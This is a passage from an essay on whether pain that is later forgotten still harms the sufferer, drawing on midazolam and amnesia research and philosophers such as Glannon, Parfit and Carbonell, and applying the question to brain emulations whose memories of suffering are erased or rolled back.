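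The same group later ran a similar experiment in a more powerful scanner, with 72 volunteers taking propofol, dexmedetomidine or fentanyl. Vogt, Simmons and colleagues report in *Modulation of human brain areas for memory and pain by propofol, dexmedetomidine, and fentanyl* that propofol impaired memory and that none of the three drugs changed pain ratings significantly. The ratings are weak evidence that the drugs left pain unchanged, because they varied too much between people to show even the effect of fentanyl, a strong painkiller. Propofol did reduce the response to shocks in the insula, the amygdala and the anterior cingulate, regions that help to make pain unpleasant. A drug that blocks memory might therefore also reduce the distress of an experience, and a simple pain rating could fail to show it.

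That possibility matters for midazolam too, since one of its main uses is to calm people. A patient might rate a pain at 7 with or without the drug and yet mind it less with the drug. Vogt's volunteers rated pain on a single scale, which could not separate intensity from distress. They also knew that the shocks would be brief and that they could leave the study, so they probably had less fear for midazolam to relieve than many patients do.

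Midazolam may also affect the pain patients feel after a procedure, once the sedation has worn off. *Modulating Influence of State Anxiety on the Effect of Midazolam on Postsurgical Pain* found that hernia patients who received more midazolam tended to have less pain in the following week, but only if they had not been very anxious beforehand. Among the most anxious patients, each extra milligram was associated with roughly double the odds of chronic pain three months later. Both findings are only associations, and the second is statistically fragile, with a plausible range from almost no increase in the odds to more than a fourfold increase.

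### Pain at the time and pain recalled later

The clearest test in hospital would be to have patients rate their pain during a procedure and again the next day, some with midazolam and some without. If the drug only blocked memory, the two groups would differ only in their next-day ratings. Many clinical studies collect ratings only afterwards, so a lower rating under midazolam could reflect either less pain or less memory of it.

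Alzanad, Feyaza and Chapanduka compared patients given only a local anaesthetic with patients also given midazolam in *A study of patient‐reported pain during bone marrow aspiration and biopsy*. The procedure involves pushing a needle into bone, and the local anaesthetic did not eliminate the pain. Higher doses of midazolam were associated with lower pain scores, and the researchers concluded that midazolam controls pain effectively. But they collected the scores at least two weeks after the procedure and acknowledged that they could not easily assess how much amnesia had contributed, so the patients may have felt less pain or may have felt just as much and forgotten it.

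In the colonoscopy trial by Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, patients rated their pain both during the procedure and afterward, and most of them had midazolam. The two sets of ratings covered slightly different things, so comparing them directly is not very informative, but the later ratings don't suggest that midazolam had erased the memory of the pain. Most doses were low, and the drug's effect on memory varies a lot from person to person.

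The Medical Republic's *But hey, it's ok if they don't remember it, right?* describes an international study of about 340 adults aged 18 to 40 under general anaesthesia. After the patients had breathing tubes in place, but before surgery began, researchers asked them to squeeze a hand, and to squeeze it twice if they were in pain. About 11 per cent responded, and half of those signalled pain. None remembered responding, so questioning them only after the operation would have missed these reports of pain. The drugs and depth of sedation differed from those used in an endoscopy, so the figures don't show how often patients feel pain under midazolam.

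Reports from patients who do remember give a misleading picture for the same reason. The Irish Times' *The time I woke on the operating table* is an account by a woman who came round during a gastroscopy under midazolam, choking on the tube and fighting the staff, and had flashbacks and nightmares afterwards. She cites research by the anaesthetist George Mashour in which about three in 10,000 patients reported unwanted awareness under sedation or other anaesthesia short of general. In a voluntary registry of patients with such memories, 78 per cent of those who had been under conscious sedation said they had felt distress, and 40 per cent had lasting psychological effects. People with bad experiences are probably more likely to join a registry. And a patient who struggled just as hard but forgot it would not appear in either figure. (Whether such a patient could still be left with a fear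 they can't explain is a separate matter, and the evidence on it is mixed.)

### Glannon's account of harm

Glannon published an account of forgotten pain in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2014, and several philosophers and doctors replied. He was mainly concerned with patients who wake by accident during general anaesthesia. He estimates that patients wake and later remember it in one or two operations per thousand. On his definition, an event harms someone if it defeats their interests and makes them worse off. Everyone has an interest in avoiding pain, so a patient who wakes and feels the surgeon cutting is harmed even if they never form a memory of it.

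Glannon then separates pain from suffering. Some brain networks register where and how strongly something hurts, and others produce the emotional response. He thinks the emotional response is more harmful than the sensation. A patient whose sensory networks were active without the emotional ones could feel pain without suffering, and the harm would last only as long as the pain.

Suffering can also come from expecting more pain. Someone who remembers a cut they just felt may dread the next one. A drug that stops the memory from forming removes the basis for that dread, and it also prevents the flashbacks and anxiety that might have followed the operation. So amnesia limits the harm to what the patient goes through at the time, but it doesn't undo that harm.

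Glannon accepts that a doctor may tell an endoscopy patient to expect minor discomfort that she will not remember, since this may reduce her anxiety. He thinks it would be wrong to tell a patient facing major surgery that any pain she felt would not be bad for her because she would forget it. His reasons are that such pain should not occur, that it would be much worse than the discomfort of an endoscopy, and that nobody could predict whether she would forget it. His argument would be weaker for an emulation whose operators could guarantee the amnesia. But his definition of harm gives a more general reason, because it covers even pain that is certain to be forgotten.

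In one reply, the philosopher Neil Levy questioned whether the harm of pain lies in how it feels, citing pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which people report feeling pain but don't seem to mind it. Glannon responded in *Intraoperative awareness* that midazolam may have a similar calming effect on sedated patients, but that this doesn't mean their pain has no felt quality. If Levy is right, a patient who rates a pain at 7 but is untroubled by it may have suffered little harm, so a doctor monitoring sedation would need to know whether the pain bothered the patient as well as how strong it was.

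Shepherd, in *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, suggested reducing the harm without blocking any memory. If doctors warned patients that they might wake during surgery and described what it could be like, those who did wake might be less likely to think that something had gone horribly wrong. Shepherd's evidence is indirect. Women who feel more in control during childbirth have lower rates of post-traumatic stress, and so do intensive care patients whose carers keep a diary of their treatment for them to read later. The diaries help patients fill gaps in their memory, which suggests that less memory is not always better. But Shepherd acknowledges that a woman in labour can speak and move, whereas a patient who wakes during surgery may be paralysed, and that the effect of a warning would have to be tested.

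Salis and Brenna (2022), in *Ethics of Amnestics and Analgesics*, draw a similar distinction to Glannon's. Phenomenal pain is the immediate sensation, which painkillers treat. Abstract pain is everything else about a painful experience, including its lasting effects on thought and behaviour, and drugs that block memory treat that. They define harm more narrowly than Glannon does, as a lasting fall in someone's wellbeing below what a reasonable person would find acceptable, partly so that doctors who give injections do not count as harming their patients. On that definition, an hour of agony that left no trace might not be a harm. This follows from the word "lasting", not from any argument that brief agony is harmless, and they could exclude a minute's discomfort from a needle just as well by saying that it is too mild.

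In *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics*, Julian Savulescu asked whether patients who wake during surgery should be compensated. On Glannon's account, they would have suffered a harm that could be compensated even if they remembered nothing. By blocking the memory, the hospital would have prevented further damage, much as it would by treating an infection it had caused.

### What doctors accept under conscious sedation

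Davidson pointed out that patients already routinely feel pain that they later forget. In conscious sedation, used for procedures such as endoscopies and setting broken bones, doctors typically give midazolam with a painkiller to keep the patient drowsy and comfortable but still able to respond. "In many cases, the patient will wince or wriggle," he wrote, as quoted in The Irish Times, and some patients even say that it hurts, but the vast majority remember nothing. In Salis and Brenna's summary, doctors act as if some pain is permissible when a drug will stop the patient from remembering it.

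Davidson was describing a compromise more than recommending it. In an interview for the newspaper article, he said doctors recognise their patients are quite often distressed and rely on most of them forgetting. He added that distress is obviously not the aim and that the right dose is hard to find.

Doctors who use midazolam tolerate some pain that patients will forget, but this doesn't show that they think such pain is harmless, because they also tolerate pain that patients will remember. For example, nurses give vaccinations without an anaesthetic, even though the injection hurts and patients remember it. In both cases the pain is usually brief and limited, the patient benefits from the procedure, and preventing the pain completely would have drawbacks. Opioids can slow a patient's breathing and cause nausea, and general anaesthesia needs more staff and equipment and carries more risk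 than a short procedure may justify.

Doctors may still accept more pain during an endoscopy if midazolam will make the patient forget it. Glannon's account can explain this without giving the pain any less weight. A patient who forgets is spared later distress, so the total harm is smaller even though the procedure was just as unpleasant.

A better test would be a procedure in which doctors gave a drug to block memory and nothing for pain. Salis and Brenna know of no setting where this happens, and they think it should not, partly because untreated pain raises blood pressure and stress hormones, slows healing and can lead to chronic pain, whether or not the patient remembers it. So the use of painkillers in sedated patients doesn't prove that doctors think forgotten pain matters in itself. But Salis and Brenna say that when pain is too mild to have these effects, such as the sting of a large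 needle, reducing it further is purely an ethical matter. They suggest a possible justification for conscious sedation, in which doctors keep pain just below the level that does physical damage and use a memory-blocking drug to prevent psychological after-effects. Patients would still feel a good deal of pain, and the justification is plausible only if the side effects of more painkiller are worse than that pain.

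Consent strengthens the medical case, but perhaps less than it seems to. Patients often hear that they will be awake and won't remember, but not that they may feel pain. Philosophy Now's *Iatrogenic Torture* argues that doctors should tell patients about the possibility of forgotten pain and let them judge it by their own philosophical views. Some would not mind, like most of the people Kahneman asked about the forgotten operation. Others might agree with *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear* (2014) that fear of a painful procedure is no less warranted because the patient will forget it. Aeyal Raz, an anaesthetist quoted in The Irish Times, tells his patients that they will be awake, that they may or may not remember, and that he will give them more medication if they say they are in pain. A patient who agrees on those terms has accepted a risk of pain and can still ask for relief.

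### From patients to emulations

Like a patient under midazolam, an emulation whose memory encoding was blocked would be awake and able to report pain. Vogt's experiment suggests that pain need not be much milder just because it won't be remembered. Engineers who blocked memory encoding could not assume they had also reduced the suffering the emulation felt, and would have to check.

Blocking an emulation's memory might reduce the harm of its suffering even less than midazolam does for a patient. Midazolam calms patients because it acts on receptors throughout the brain, and doctors can't get the amnesia without at least some of the other effects. If engineers froze only the connections that store explicit memories, the emulation would get no sedation or relief from anxiety. They could instead imitate the drug by changing how the emulation's GABA-A receptors behave, provided that the model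 was detailed enough to include them. That would be closer to what patients experience, though an emulation with an edited brain might not respond as a patient would.

Blocking memory could also change the experience itself if the experience is long. As Glannon's account implies, a patient who forgets each painful moment within minutes may build up less dread from one to the next. Likewise, a variant that spent several hours in terror with its memory blocked would not know how long the terror had lasted. This might spare it some despair, or the terror might come as a new shock every few minutes, without the variant ever learning that it could survive it. Researchers could find out by recording the variant's distress during the run, but they can't predict the result from the midazolam studies, which used brief pains.

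Midazolam given before a procedure may make the procedure itself easier to bear. Selective deletion and rollback, which have no equivalent in the clinic, cannot ease an emulation's experience in this way because engineers apply them only after the run has finished.

The usual reasons for leaving some pain untreated under sedation also apply poorly to an emulation. It has no lungs, so an opioid couldn't slow its breathing, and if its engineers could model a painkiller, they could raise the dose without many of the dangers that limit a doctor. They might object to using one because it would spoil the experiment, for instance by changing how the variant learns. The variant would then be enduring pain for the sake of their results, whereas a patient having an endoscopy puts up with discomfort for the sake of their own health. Unlike Raz's patients, the variant might also have no way to ask them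 to stop.

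## Effects of suffering that remain without recall

People can forget an episode completely and still flinch, feel sad or react more strongly to pain because of it. Kahneman and colleagues assumed that the man with the two toasters would use the faulty one as readily as the other once he had forgotten the shock, but a real patient with amnesia might hesitate.

### A hidden pin and a loud horn

The Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède described the best-known case in 1911. He hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with severe amnesia as they shook hands. She forgot the prick but afterwards refused to take his hand. As *Unconscious knowledge* retells it, she explained that people are known to hide pins in their hands sometimes. She seems to have mistaken something she had just learned for common knowledge.

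*The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* calls the case anecdotal, and retellings differ on whether she refused within minutes or the next day. She may also have kept a fragment of explicit memory that she didn't recognise as a memory.

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995) reported a more controlled test in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge relative to the amygdala and hippocampus in humans*. They showed people coloured slides and followed one colour with a loud horn blast. A patient with damage to the hippocampus on both sides began to sweat slightly at that colour, as healthy people did, but could not say which colour came before the horn. A patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides could name the colour but did not sweat. A third patient, with damage to both regions, did neither. The study had only one patient of each kind, so it can't show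 how often this happens, but it shows that a brain can learn a fear without keeping the facts behind it.

According to *Like a rolling stone*, people with profound amnesia can also learn the emotional value of an experience and make decisions based on it. So the man with the toasters might come to prefer the safe one without knowing why, which would spare him some shocks. A variant's fear of the place where engineers tested it would protect it only if they were going to hurt it there again.

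### Sadness that outlasts its cause

A mood can also survive the loss of a memory. Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, studied five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. The patients watched film clips about loss and death and, in a second experiment, funny ones. According to National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade*, the researchers tested what the patients remembered five to ten minutes after the films. The patients also rated their feelings before the films, straight afterwards, after the memory test and about half an hour later.

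Five healthy people remembered six to eight times as many details of the films as the patients did. The healthy people remembered about 30 details, while one patient remembered none (Medical Xpress, 2010). Yet all five patients stayed sad after their memory of the films had faded, and in two of them the sadness did not decay. One woman cried for several minutes during the sad clips, could not then recall any details, and remained sad for well over half an hour.

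Edmarie Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel repeated the experiment in 2014 with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of similar age. Discover's *the memory fades the emotion remains* reports that four of the patients could recall nothing about the sad films. All four still felt sad after the memory test, and three felt sad half an hour after the films.

In both studies, forgetting seemed to make sadness last longer. The researchers suggest that people who feel bad without knowing why keep searching for the reason, which keeps their attention on the feeling. One of Feinstein's patients said that she could accept good feelings but had to find out why she was sad. "They don't go away," she said of bad feelings. If the explanation is right, erasing a memory soon after a frightening event could prolong the distress.

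The evidence that forgetting the cause of sadness prolongs it is weaker than the evidence that sadness remains after the memory fades. In the 2014 study, people who remembered less tended to stay sad for longer, with a correlation of .37. But the calculation combined patients and healthy people, so it may partly reflect some other effect of Alzheimer's disease. Merel Kindt, a psychologist who studies fear memories, told National Geographic that Feinstein's team could easily have tested the explanation by telling the patients why they were sad. She was disappointed that they had not.

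The sadness may not have depended on any stored memory. Crying changes a person's breathing, heart rate and hormones, and the body takes time to settle. Neither study followed anyone for much more than half an hour, so they don't show that a forgotten film can leave someone sad for days. The terrified variant is most at risk if the engineers delete its memory and carry on immediately, because it could then be frightened without knowing why.

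### Pain in the first weeks of life

Evidence of longer-lasting effects comes from infants, who at several months old almost certainly can't recall an operation from their first days. In 1997, Anna Taddio and colleagues filmed 87 infants having routine vaccinations at four or six months. Some were uncircumcised. The others had been in an earlier trial that randomly assigned them a numbing cream or a placebo before circumcision. An assistant who didn't know each infant's group scored the films.

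The infants circumcised with a placebo reacted most strongly to the vaccination. The share of time they spent crying rose by 54 percentage points from before the injection, compared with 25 for the uncircumcised infants, and their pain scores rose by 5.1 centimetres on the rating scale, compared with 3.1. Infants who had received the cream fell in between. This pattern suggests that the pain of the operation caused the stronger reactions, though infants were not randomly assigned to circumcision. *Does neonatal circumcision alter behavioral pain response during subsequent routine immunizations?* (2011) examined the question again in 97 boys, but only seven of the 82 circumcised boys had gone without pain relief beforehand, so it provides little evidence about untreated pain.

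A likely mechanism is *sensitisation*, in which pain pathways respond more strongly after heavy use or injury. It doesn't require memory of the event and can begin in the spinal cord. But the review *Early Neonatal Pain* reports that children aged 10 to 12 who had surgery as newborns were less sensitive to heat and cold, while adolescents born prematurely were more sensitive to pressure. Early pain may therefore have a lasting effect on sensitivity, but researchers can't reliably predict whether it will increase or decrease.

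### Gaps in memory after intensive care

An adult's stay in intensive care is more like a long, frightening emulation run that is poorly remembered. Patients may spend days on a ventilator, sedated and delirious, and remember very little afterwards. Some have vivid memories of things that never happened, such as nurses trying to kill them.

Christina Jones and colleagues interviewed 45 intensive care patients for *Memory, delusions, and the development of acute posttraumatic stress disorder-related symptoms after intensive care* (2001). Two weeks after leaving intensive care, patients who had delusional memories but no factual ones were more anxious and depressed than the others. At eight weeks they had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The researchers suggested that even unpleasant memories of real events may partly protect patients, perhaps by helping them recognise their delusions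 as false. However, the patients with only delusional memories may have been more severely delirious, which could have harmed them in other ways.

In a randomised trial, Treggiari and colleagues (2009) compared light and deep sedation in 129 ventilated patients. Four weeks later, 37 per cent of the deeply sedated patients had trouble remembering the experience, compared with 14 per cent of the lightly sedated. Yet more of the deeply sedated patients had disturbing memories of intensive care (18 per cent against 4 per cent). They also tended to have more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, though the difference in symptoms could be due to chance.

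Trials of the intensive care diaries that Shepherd cited have had mixed results. In a 2010 trial with 352 patients, Jones and colleagues gave half the patients a diary of their stay, with photographs, a month after they left intensive care. Three months after their stay, 5 per cent of those who received the diary had developed post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 13 per cent of those still waiting for theirs. But a French trial with 657 patients, which Garrouste-Orgeas and colleagues published in 2019, found no significant benefit: 30 per cent of patients with diaries had substantial symptoms, compared with 34 per cent of those without.

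Schelling and colleagues (1998) studied 80 survivors of severe lung failure and found more post-traumatic stress in those who remembered several frightening experiences from intensive care. A patchy memory may be worse than a clear one or none. A selective deletion that removed the facts of the variant's run but left scattered images of it might create such a patchy memory. A complete deletion might not, but none of these studies tested one.

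### Chronic pain that went away with memory

Amnesia has apparently relieved chronic pain in a few patients. *Sudden amnesia resulting in pain relief* (2007) describes two people with long histories of severe pain and opioid dependence who had much less pain after losing their memories. Gaudon's *Can We Forget About Chronic Pain?* summarises their histories. One was a 47-year-old woman with abdominal pain who had at least five seizures during a year in hospital and forgot the entire stay. Six months after going home, she rated her pain at 1 or 2 and took a painkiller only occasionally. The other, a 57-year-old architect with back and leg pain, lost part of his memory and later nearly all of it. His doctors withdrew his opioids, and he did not complain of more pain. Over the next two years, some of his memory and some of his pain returned.

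Chon, Hahn and colleagues describe a third case in *Amnesia and Pain Relief after Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation in a Cancer Pain Patient*. A 48-year-old woman whose breast cancer had spread to her bones rated her pain at 9 or 10 out of 10 despite 300 milligrams of morphine a day. After an injection near her spine, she had a seizure and her heart stopped. When she recovered, she had lost three years of memories, her pain was down to 1, and she no longer needed morphine. She could evidently still feel pain, because when the cancer later broke a bone in her arm, she rated that pain at 7 or 8. But the old pain in her back and chest did not return before she died two months later.

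These cases fit the theory that chronic pain is partly learned. When a patient expects a movement to hurt and it does, day after day, the brain activity that produces the pain may grow stronger. If amnesia disrupted that learning, it could reduce the pain even though the original injury was still there.

Ingraham, in *Can you forget pain?*, is sceptical because the two patients from 2007 were extremely ill and many other things could explain their recovery. He found no other reports of the kind, but Chon's case is one. Seizures or a lack of oxygen could have damaged brain regions involved in both pain and memory, causing both the amnesia and the relief. Doctors are also more likely to publish a case in which pain vanished with memory than one in which it didn't. Chon and colleagues say they do not know what caused the relief.

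If amnesia did relieve these patients, erasure might sometimes reduce later suffering by more than removing flashbacks alone would. But all three lost memories of far more than one painful episode, so their cases provide little evidence about what deleting a single episode could achieve.

### Reconsolidation and the erasure of fear

When recalling a memory makes it unstable, it has to stabilise again, a process called *reconsolidation*. This takes a few hours, and a drug has to act before it is complete. Not every reminder makes a memory unstable, but one that includes something unexpected seems more likely to.

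In a 2000 study, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. A day later they played the tone again and injected the rats' amygdalas with anisomycin, which blocks protein production. When the rats next heard the tone, they froze much less than untreated rats. The drug had no such effect if the researchers injected it without replaying the tone, or six hours after replaying it.

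But an animal that no longer shows a memory may still have it. In *Engram cells retain memory under retrograde amnesia*, Ryan, Roy and colleagues (2015) gave mice anisomycin to stop them from consolidating a fear of a place where they had received a shock. The mice no longer froze there, but they froze again when light was used to activate neurons that had been active during the original learning. The drug had apparently left at least some of the memory in place, though ordinary reminders no longer brought it back.

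Kindt and colleagues (2009) trained 60 people to fear pictures of spiders by pairing the pictures with shocks. A day later, some of them took propranolol before seeing the picture again. On the third day, those who had taken the drug still expected a shock, but the picture no longer made them startle more. The reverse happened to Feinstein's patients, whose feelings persisted after they had lost the facts. Later attempts to repeat the propranolol result have not always succeeded. Chalkia and colleagues reported in *Acute but not permanent effects of propranolol on fear memory expression in humans* (2019) that the drug's effect did not last.

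Results with real trauma are also mixed. Brunet and colleagues (2018) gave 60 patients with post-traumatic stress disorder either propranolol or a placebo before weekly sessions in which they recalled the trauma. Symptoms fell further with propranolol. Wood and colleagues had earlier found no benefit in three studies that measured patients' bodily reactions to descriptions of their own traumas.

Two experiments targeted the explicit memory instead. Kroes and colleagues (2014) taught two illustrated stories to people with depression. A week later, they reminded the patients of one story just before electroconvulsive therapy, which induces a seizure under anaesthesia. The next day, patients did no better than guessing on questions about that story but still remembered the other. Galarza Vallejo and colleagues (2019) tested propofol instead of a seizure in 50 participants. The drug impaired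 memory only for the upsetting part of the story they had just recalled, and only after a day. This qualifies the view that propofol cannot affect memories a patient already has.

A slideshow is much easier to forget than a trauma, and neither experiment tested whether any implicit effect remained. As of 2026, doctors had no established treatment that removed both a traumatic memory and the fear it had caused.

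### What selective deletion would have to remove

Coninx, Ling and McCarroll, in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia*, distinguish three ways of remembering pain. A person can know facts about the pain (for example, that it was sharp), relive how it felt, or avoid whatever caused it. Each can survive without the others. If engineers deleted the variant's ability to describe and relive its terror, it might still avoid anything connected with the run.

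A conditioned fear would probably lie mostly in altered connections in and around the amygdala, not where the variant stores its explicit memory of the run. Pain may leave a further trace. *Pain flashbacks in posttraumatic stress disorder* (2004) describes two patients who had been awake during surgery under general anaesthesia. For years afterwards, reminders of the operation set off pain that resembled the surgical pain in kind and location. The patients may have remembered the surgery, so these are not clear cases of an effect without recall. But their flashbacks suggest that the brain can store how a pain felt as well as the facts about it.

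A low mood might depend on the levels of signalling chemicals and stress hormones when the run stopped, rather than on connections. Engineers who compared only connection strengths before and after the run would then miss it. They might also miss sensitisation if it was in a simulated spinal cord that they treated as part of the body.

Retrograde amnesia in people gives no clear guide to how much of suffering's effect would remain after an emulation's memory of it was erased. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* mentions one man who lost his memories and had difficulty recognising food, but still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Another patient, a heavy smoker, stopped completely when his amnesia began. Neither had a known brain injury that would explain the memory loss, so researchers can't say which part of the brain's learning had changed.

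Rollback removes conditioned fear, sensitisation and altered mood together, if the snapshot includes chemical levels and pain pathways as well as neural connections. If engineers restored the brain but left a simulated body running, the restarted emulation could wake with a racing heart and high stress hormones without knowing why.

### How operators could test for what is left

The engineers should test a variant after a selective deletion instead of relying on what it tells them. Tramoni, Khalfa and colleagues (2008), in *Undifferentiation of Somatic Responses to Emotions in a Case of Functional Amnesia*, studied a patient who had lost the memory of his past and complained that his emotions had gone flat. They showed him peaceful and frightening videos, asked what he felt, and measured his sweating and facial muscle activity. Engineers could take equivalent measurements from an emulation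 and look directly at activity in its amygdala.

| What may remain | Possible test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioned fear | Mix sights and sounds from the run with neutral ones | More alarm at those from the run |
| Sensitisation | Apply a brief, very mild discomfort | More distress than in a comparison copy |
| Altered mood | Record mood repeatedly without any reminder | Unusual sadness or anxiety |
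| Learned avoidance | Offer two equally good options, one linked to the run | Consistent refusal of that option |

The estimated effect of the terror depends on which copy the variant is compared with. Suppose a sound from the run produces an alarm score of 18 in the variant after deletion and 10 in a copy started from the snapshot taken before the run. The terror may not explain the whole difference, because the variant also spent several hours learning other things. The engineers could start another copy from the same snapshot and give it the same hours without the terror. If that copy scores 12, the best estimate is that the terror accounts for 6 of the 8 extra points. Doctors have no comparison this close for a patient. But each copy may itself be conscious, so the tests should be mild enough not to harm it.

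A normal score would be reassuring but not conclusive. Fears that seem to have gone can return after a delay, in a new setting or after another fright, so the engineers would need to repeat the tests. The tests could also leave out the cue that triggers the fear. If the variant's terror began when a clock struck, it might still react normally to pictures of the laboratory.

The variant's silence is much weaker evidence. If the variant doesn't know the run took place, it can't report that it is still afraid because of it. It may regard its fear as part of its character, or explain it as Claparède's patient explained hers. It may also be unable to describe a slight but constant unease, particularly if the edit damaged its speech.

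Infants can seem calm while their nervous systems still respond to pain. *Neonatal pain* reports that a sugar solution reduces newborns' visible reactions to painful procedures, but doesn't reduce the spinal reflex or the response in the brain's cortex, or prevent them from becoming more sensitive to pain.

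## The argument that forgotten suffering counts in full

Suppose a selective deletion passes all of these tests. The variant has no memory of the run, no fear left over from it and no unexplained low mood, so the engineers have ended its later suffering. The hours of terror are a separate matter. The moment-based measure counts them in full, but only by assumption. A short argument supports the assumption:

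1. Felt suffering is bad for the sufferer because of how it feels when it occurs.
2. Nothing that happens later changes how it felt.
3. Erasure happens later.

It follows that erasure leaves the badness of the felt suffering as it was.

Few people would dispute that the past is fixed in this sense. Even if the engineers deleted their log as well as the memory, the variant would still have been terrified. Selective deletion and rollback fit the third premise by definition. Blocked encoding acts during the episode, but the same conclusion follows unless it also dulls the terror.

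The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that suffering is bad entirely because of how it feels. If an hour of agony were also bad because of its place in a whole life, as some theories hold, a later event could change that part of its badness.

Under this argument, erasure can still do some good. Suppose the terror adds up to 26 points of distress, as in the short run described earlier, and flashbacks would add another 10. Erasing the memory reduces the total from 36 to 26, but no further.

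### No memory, no difference

The philosopher Joel Marks recalls in Philosophy Now that his doctor took the opposite view. Marks was considering a sedative for minor skin surgery, and the doctor told him that sedated patients sometimes cry or shout during the injection, but that "if you don't remember it, it didn't happen". Marks replied that, by the same reasoning, no pain in anyone's life would matter, because nobody remembers it after death. The doctor answered that only a living person can remember or fail to remember. Marks decided against the sedative.

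Derek Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) has a better example involving death. A man who knows he is about to die learns that his death will be painful. Parfit thinks the man has reason to be concerned, although he will never remember the pain. The doctor's point about the word "remember" doesn't apply here, because the man is alive both when he hears the news and when he feels the pain.

A 2013 post on the blog Conscious Entities states the doctor's view more carefully. If I have forgotten a pain, my mind is in exactly the same state as if I had never had it, so there is no difference for me to worry about. Forgetting rarely leaves a human mind in exactly that state, but a rollback could do so for an emulation.

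The comparison covers only the present. A rolled-back variant may be no worse off now than a copy that never suffered, just as two people can be equally healthy today even though one of them spent last year in agony. But the three-premise argument is about the hours of the run, during which only the variant suffered.

The same post also discusses whether a false memory of pain would be a cause for concern. On the three-premise argument it would be, but only because recalling it might cause distress. Perfect erasure is the reverse case, since the pain was felt but no memory of it remains to cause distress later.

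### A surgical drug and an offer of money

In *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, Dennett (1978) imagined a surgical drug that he called an amnestic. The philosophers Kind and Rapaport (2011), answering a reader's question about a colonoscopy, explain that the patient feels the pain but is paralysed, so nobody can see it, and afterwards remembers nothing. A prominent anaesthetist told Dennett that in practice, when doctors suspected a patient had been awake during an operation, they sometimes gave scopolamine, which interferes with memory, "to get us off the hook", though it didn't always work.

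Suppose a hospital offers patients either this drug or a true anaesthetic. The two are equally safe, cost the same, and leave no hidden fear or physical damage. In both cases the surgeon sees a still body, and the patient wakes up with nothing to report. The only difference is that patients given this drug feel pain during the operation. If forgotten pain didn't matter, patients would have no reason to prefer the anaesthetic, but most surely would prefer it.

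Engineers could do something similar to a variant by blocking its memory and disconnecting its speech and movement. They would see a variant that was quiet during the run and contented afterward. Unlike the surgeon, they could examine the variant's internal states from the run if they had recorded them.

The first premise is about suffering rather than the intensity of pain because, as Levy said, a patient may feel a pain and not mind it. Dennett mentions patients who receive morphine after a pain has started and say that the pain is as intense as ever but no longer bothers them.

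Kind proposes a different test. A stranger offers you $10,000 to undergo an hour of torture. You will be in extreme agony, but afterwards the torturer will give you a drug that makes you forget all of it. She argues that if we are not inclined to accept, we must think that unremembered pain is still pain. She invites the reader to change the terms, such as by raising the reward to $1 million or extending the torture to three weeks.

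Refusing the offer shows that forgotten pain counts for something, but not that it counts in full. Someone who gave it half its usual weight might refuse too. Accepting $1 million doesn't show that the pain counts for nothing, because people also accept money for pain they will remember.

Comparing prices would be more informative. Suppose someone would accept $80,000 for an hour of torture that they would remember, with $30,000 of that for the nightmares and other after-effects. If they give forgotten pain its full weight, they should ask for about $50,000 when the torturer provides a drug that erases the memory. If they ask for only $20,000, they are discounting the pain itself. But people may not know their own prices, and some would ask for more because they didn't trust the torturer's drug.

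Both tests also rely on people's existing beliefs, which conflict. Many people who would choose the anaesthetic over Dennett's drug might still care little about the pain of the forgotten operation, as most of the people Kahneman asked did. At least one of these reactions must be mistaken, unless the patient has some other reason to choose the anaesthetic.

### Why people fear forgotten pain less

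In *Amnesia, Anesthesia, and Warranted Fear*, Vanessa Carbonell defends the fear of forgotten pain and argues that it is a mistake to be reassured by the amnesia. She identifies three errors that might explain why people make this mistake.

A patient who dismisses future pain because they will forget it may have a mistaken view of personal identity. They may think of the person on the operating table as somebody else, because no memory will connect that person to the one who wakes up. But the patient who is afraid now will be the one lying there. Parfit discusses writers who hold that people may rationally ignore a future period that memory will not link to the rest of their lives. He points out that their view applies only if the patient loses their earlier memories during the operation and also forgets the operation afterwards. Ordinary sedated patients know who they are and remember arriving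 at the hospital.

Another error is to imagine the wrong moment. A patient who wants to know whether to fear the procedure should imagine undergoing it in the morning. It is easy to imagine the afternoon instead, when the patient may wake up in the recovery room feeling fine and remembering nothing.

The third error is a mistaken way of using past evidence to predict future experiences. Someone who has already had several colonoscopies under midazolam may remember no pain from any of them and conclude that the next one won't hurt. But they would probably remember no pain even if all of them had been agonising. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the last procedure hurt, and the drug removes the memory of a painful procedure in 95 patients out of 100. Remembering nothing should lower the patient's estimate only to about 49 per cent:

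0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49

If operators roll back a variant, it can't tell from its lack of bad memories whether it suffered in earlier runs, because a rollback always removes those memories. For the same reason, the engineers would be wrong to take the variant's calm at the start of each run as evidence that earlier runs had been bearable.

### Ten hours yesterday or one hour today

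A case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) seems to count against this argument. A patient wakes up in hospital. He needs an operation that is completely safe but very painful, and he can't have an anaesthetic because he has to cooperate with the surgeon. Afterwards, the hospital gives patients a drug that removes their memory of the last few hours. His nurse knows the facts about two patients but can't remember which of them he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today.

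Parfit would much rather be the patient who suffered for ten hours yesterday than the one who will suffer for one hour today, and he expects most people to agree. He prefers yesterday's pain because it is over. The patient will forget today's operation too, so amnesia can't explain the preference. The preference therefore doesn't show that ten hours of forgotten pain is less bad than one hour of pain.

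In the story, the drug makes the comparison between past and future pain fair. A patient facing an operation today can only believe that it will hurt and imagine how much. If he remembered yesterday's operation, he would have more than belief and imagination to go on, and the memory might itself be painful. Without the memory, he can think about past and future pain in the same way.

In Parfit's second version, the patient remembers suffering yesterday but not for how long. Either he suffered for five hours and the treatment is finished, or he suffered for two hours and has another hour to come. He still prefers to have suffered for five hours, although the alternative involves only three hours of pain in total.

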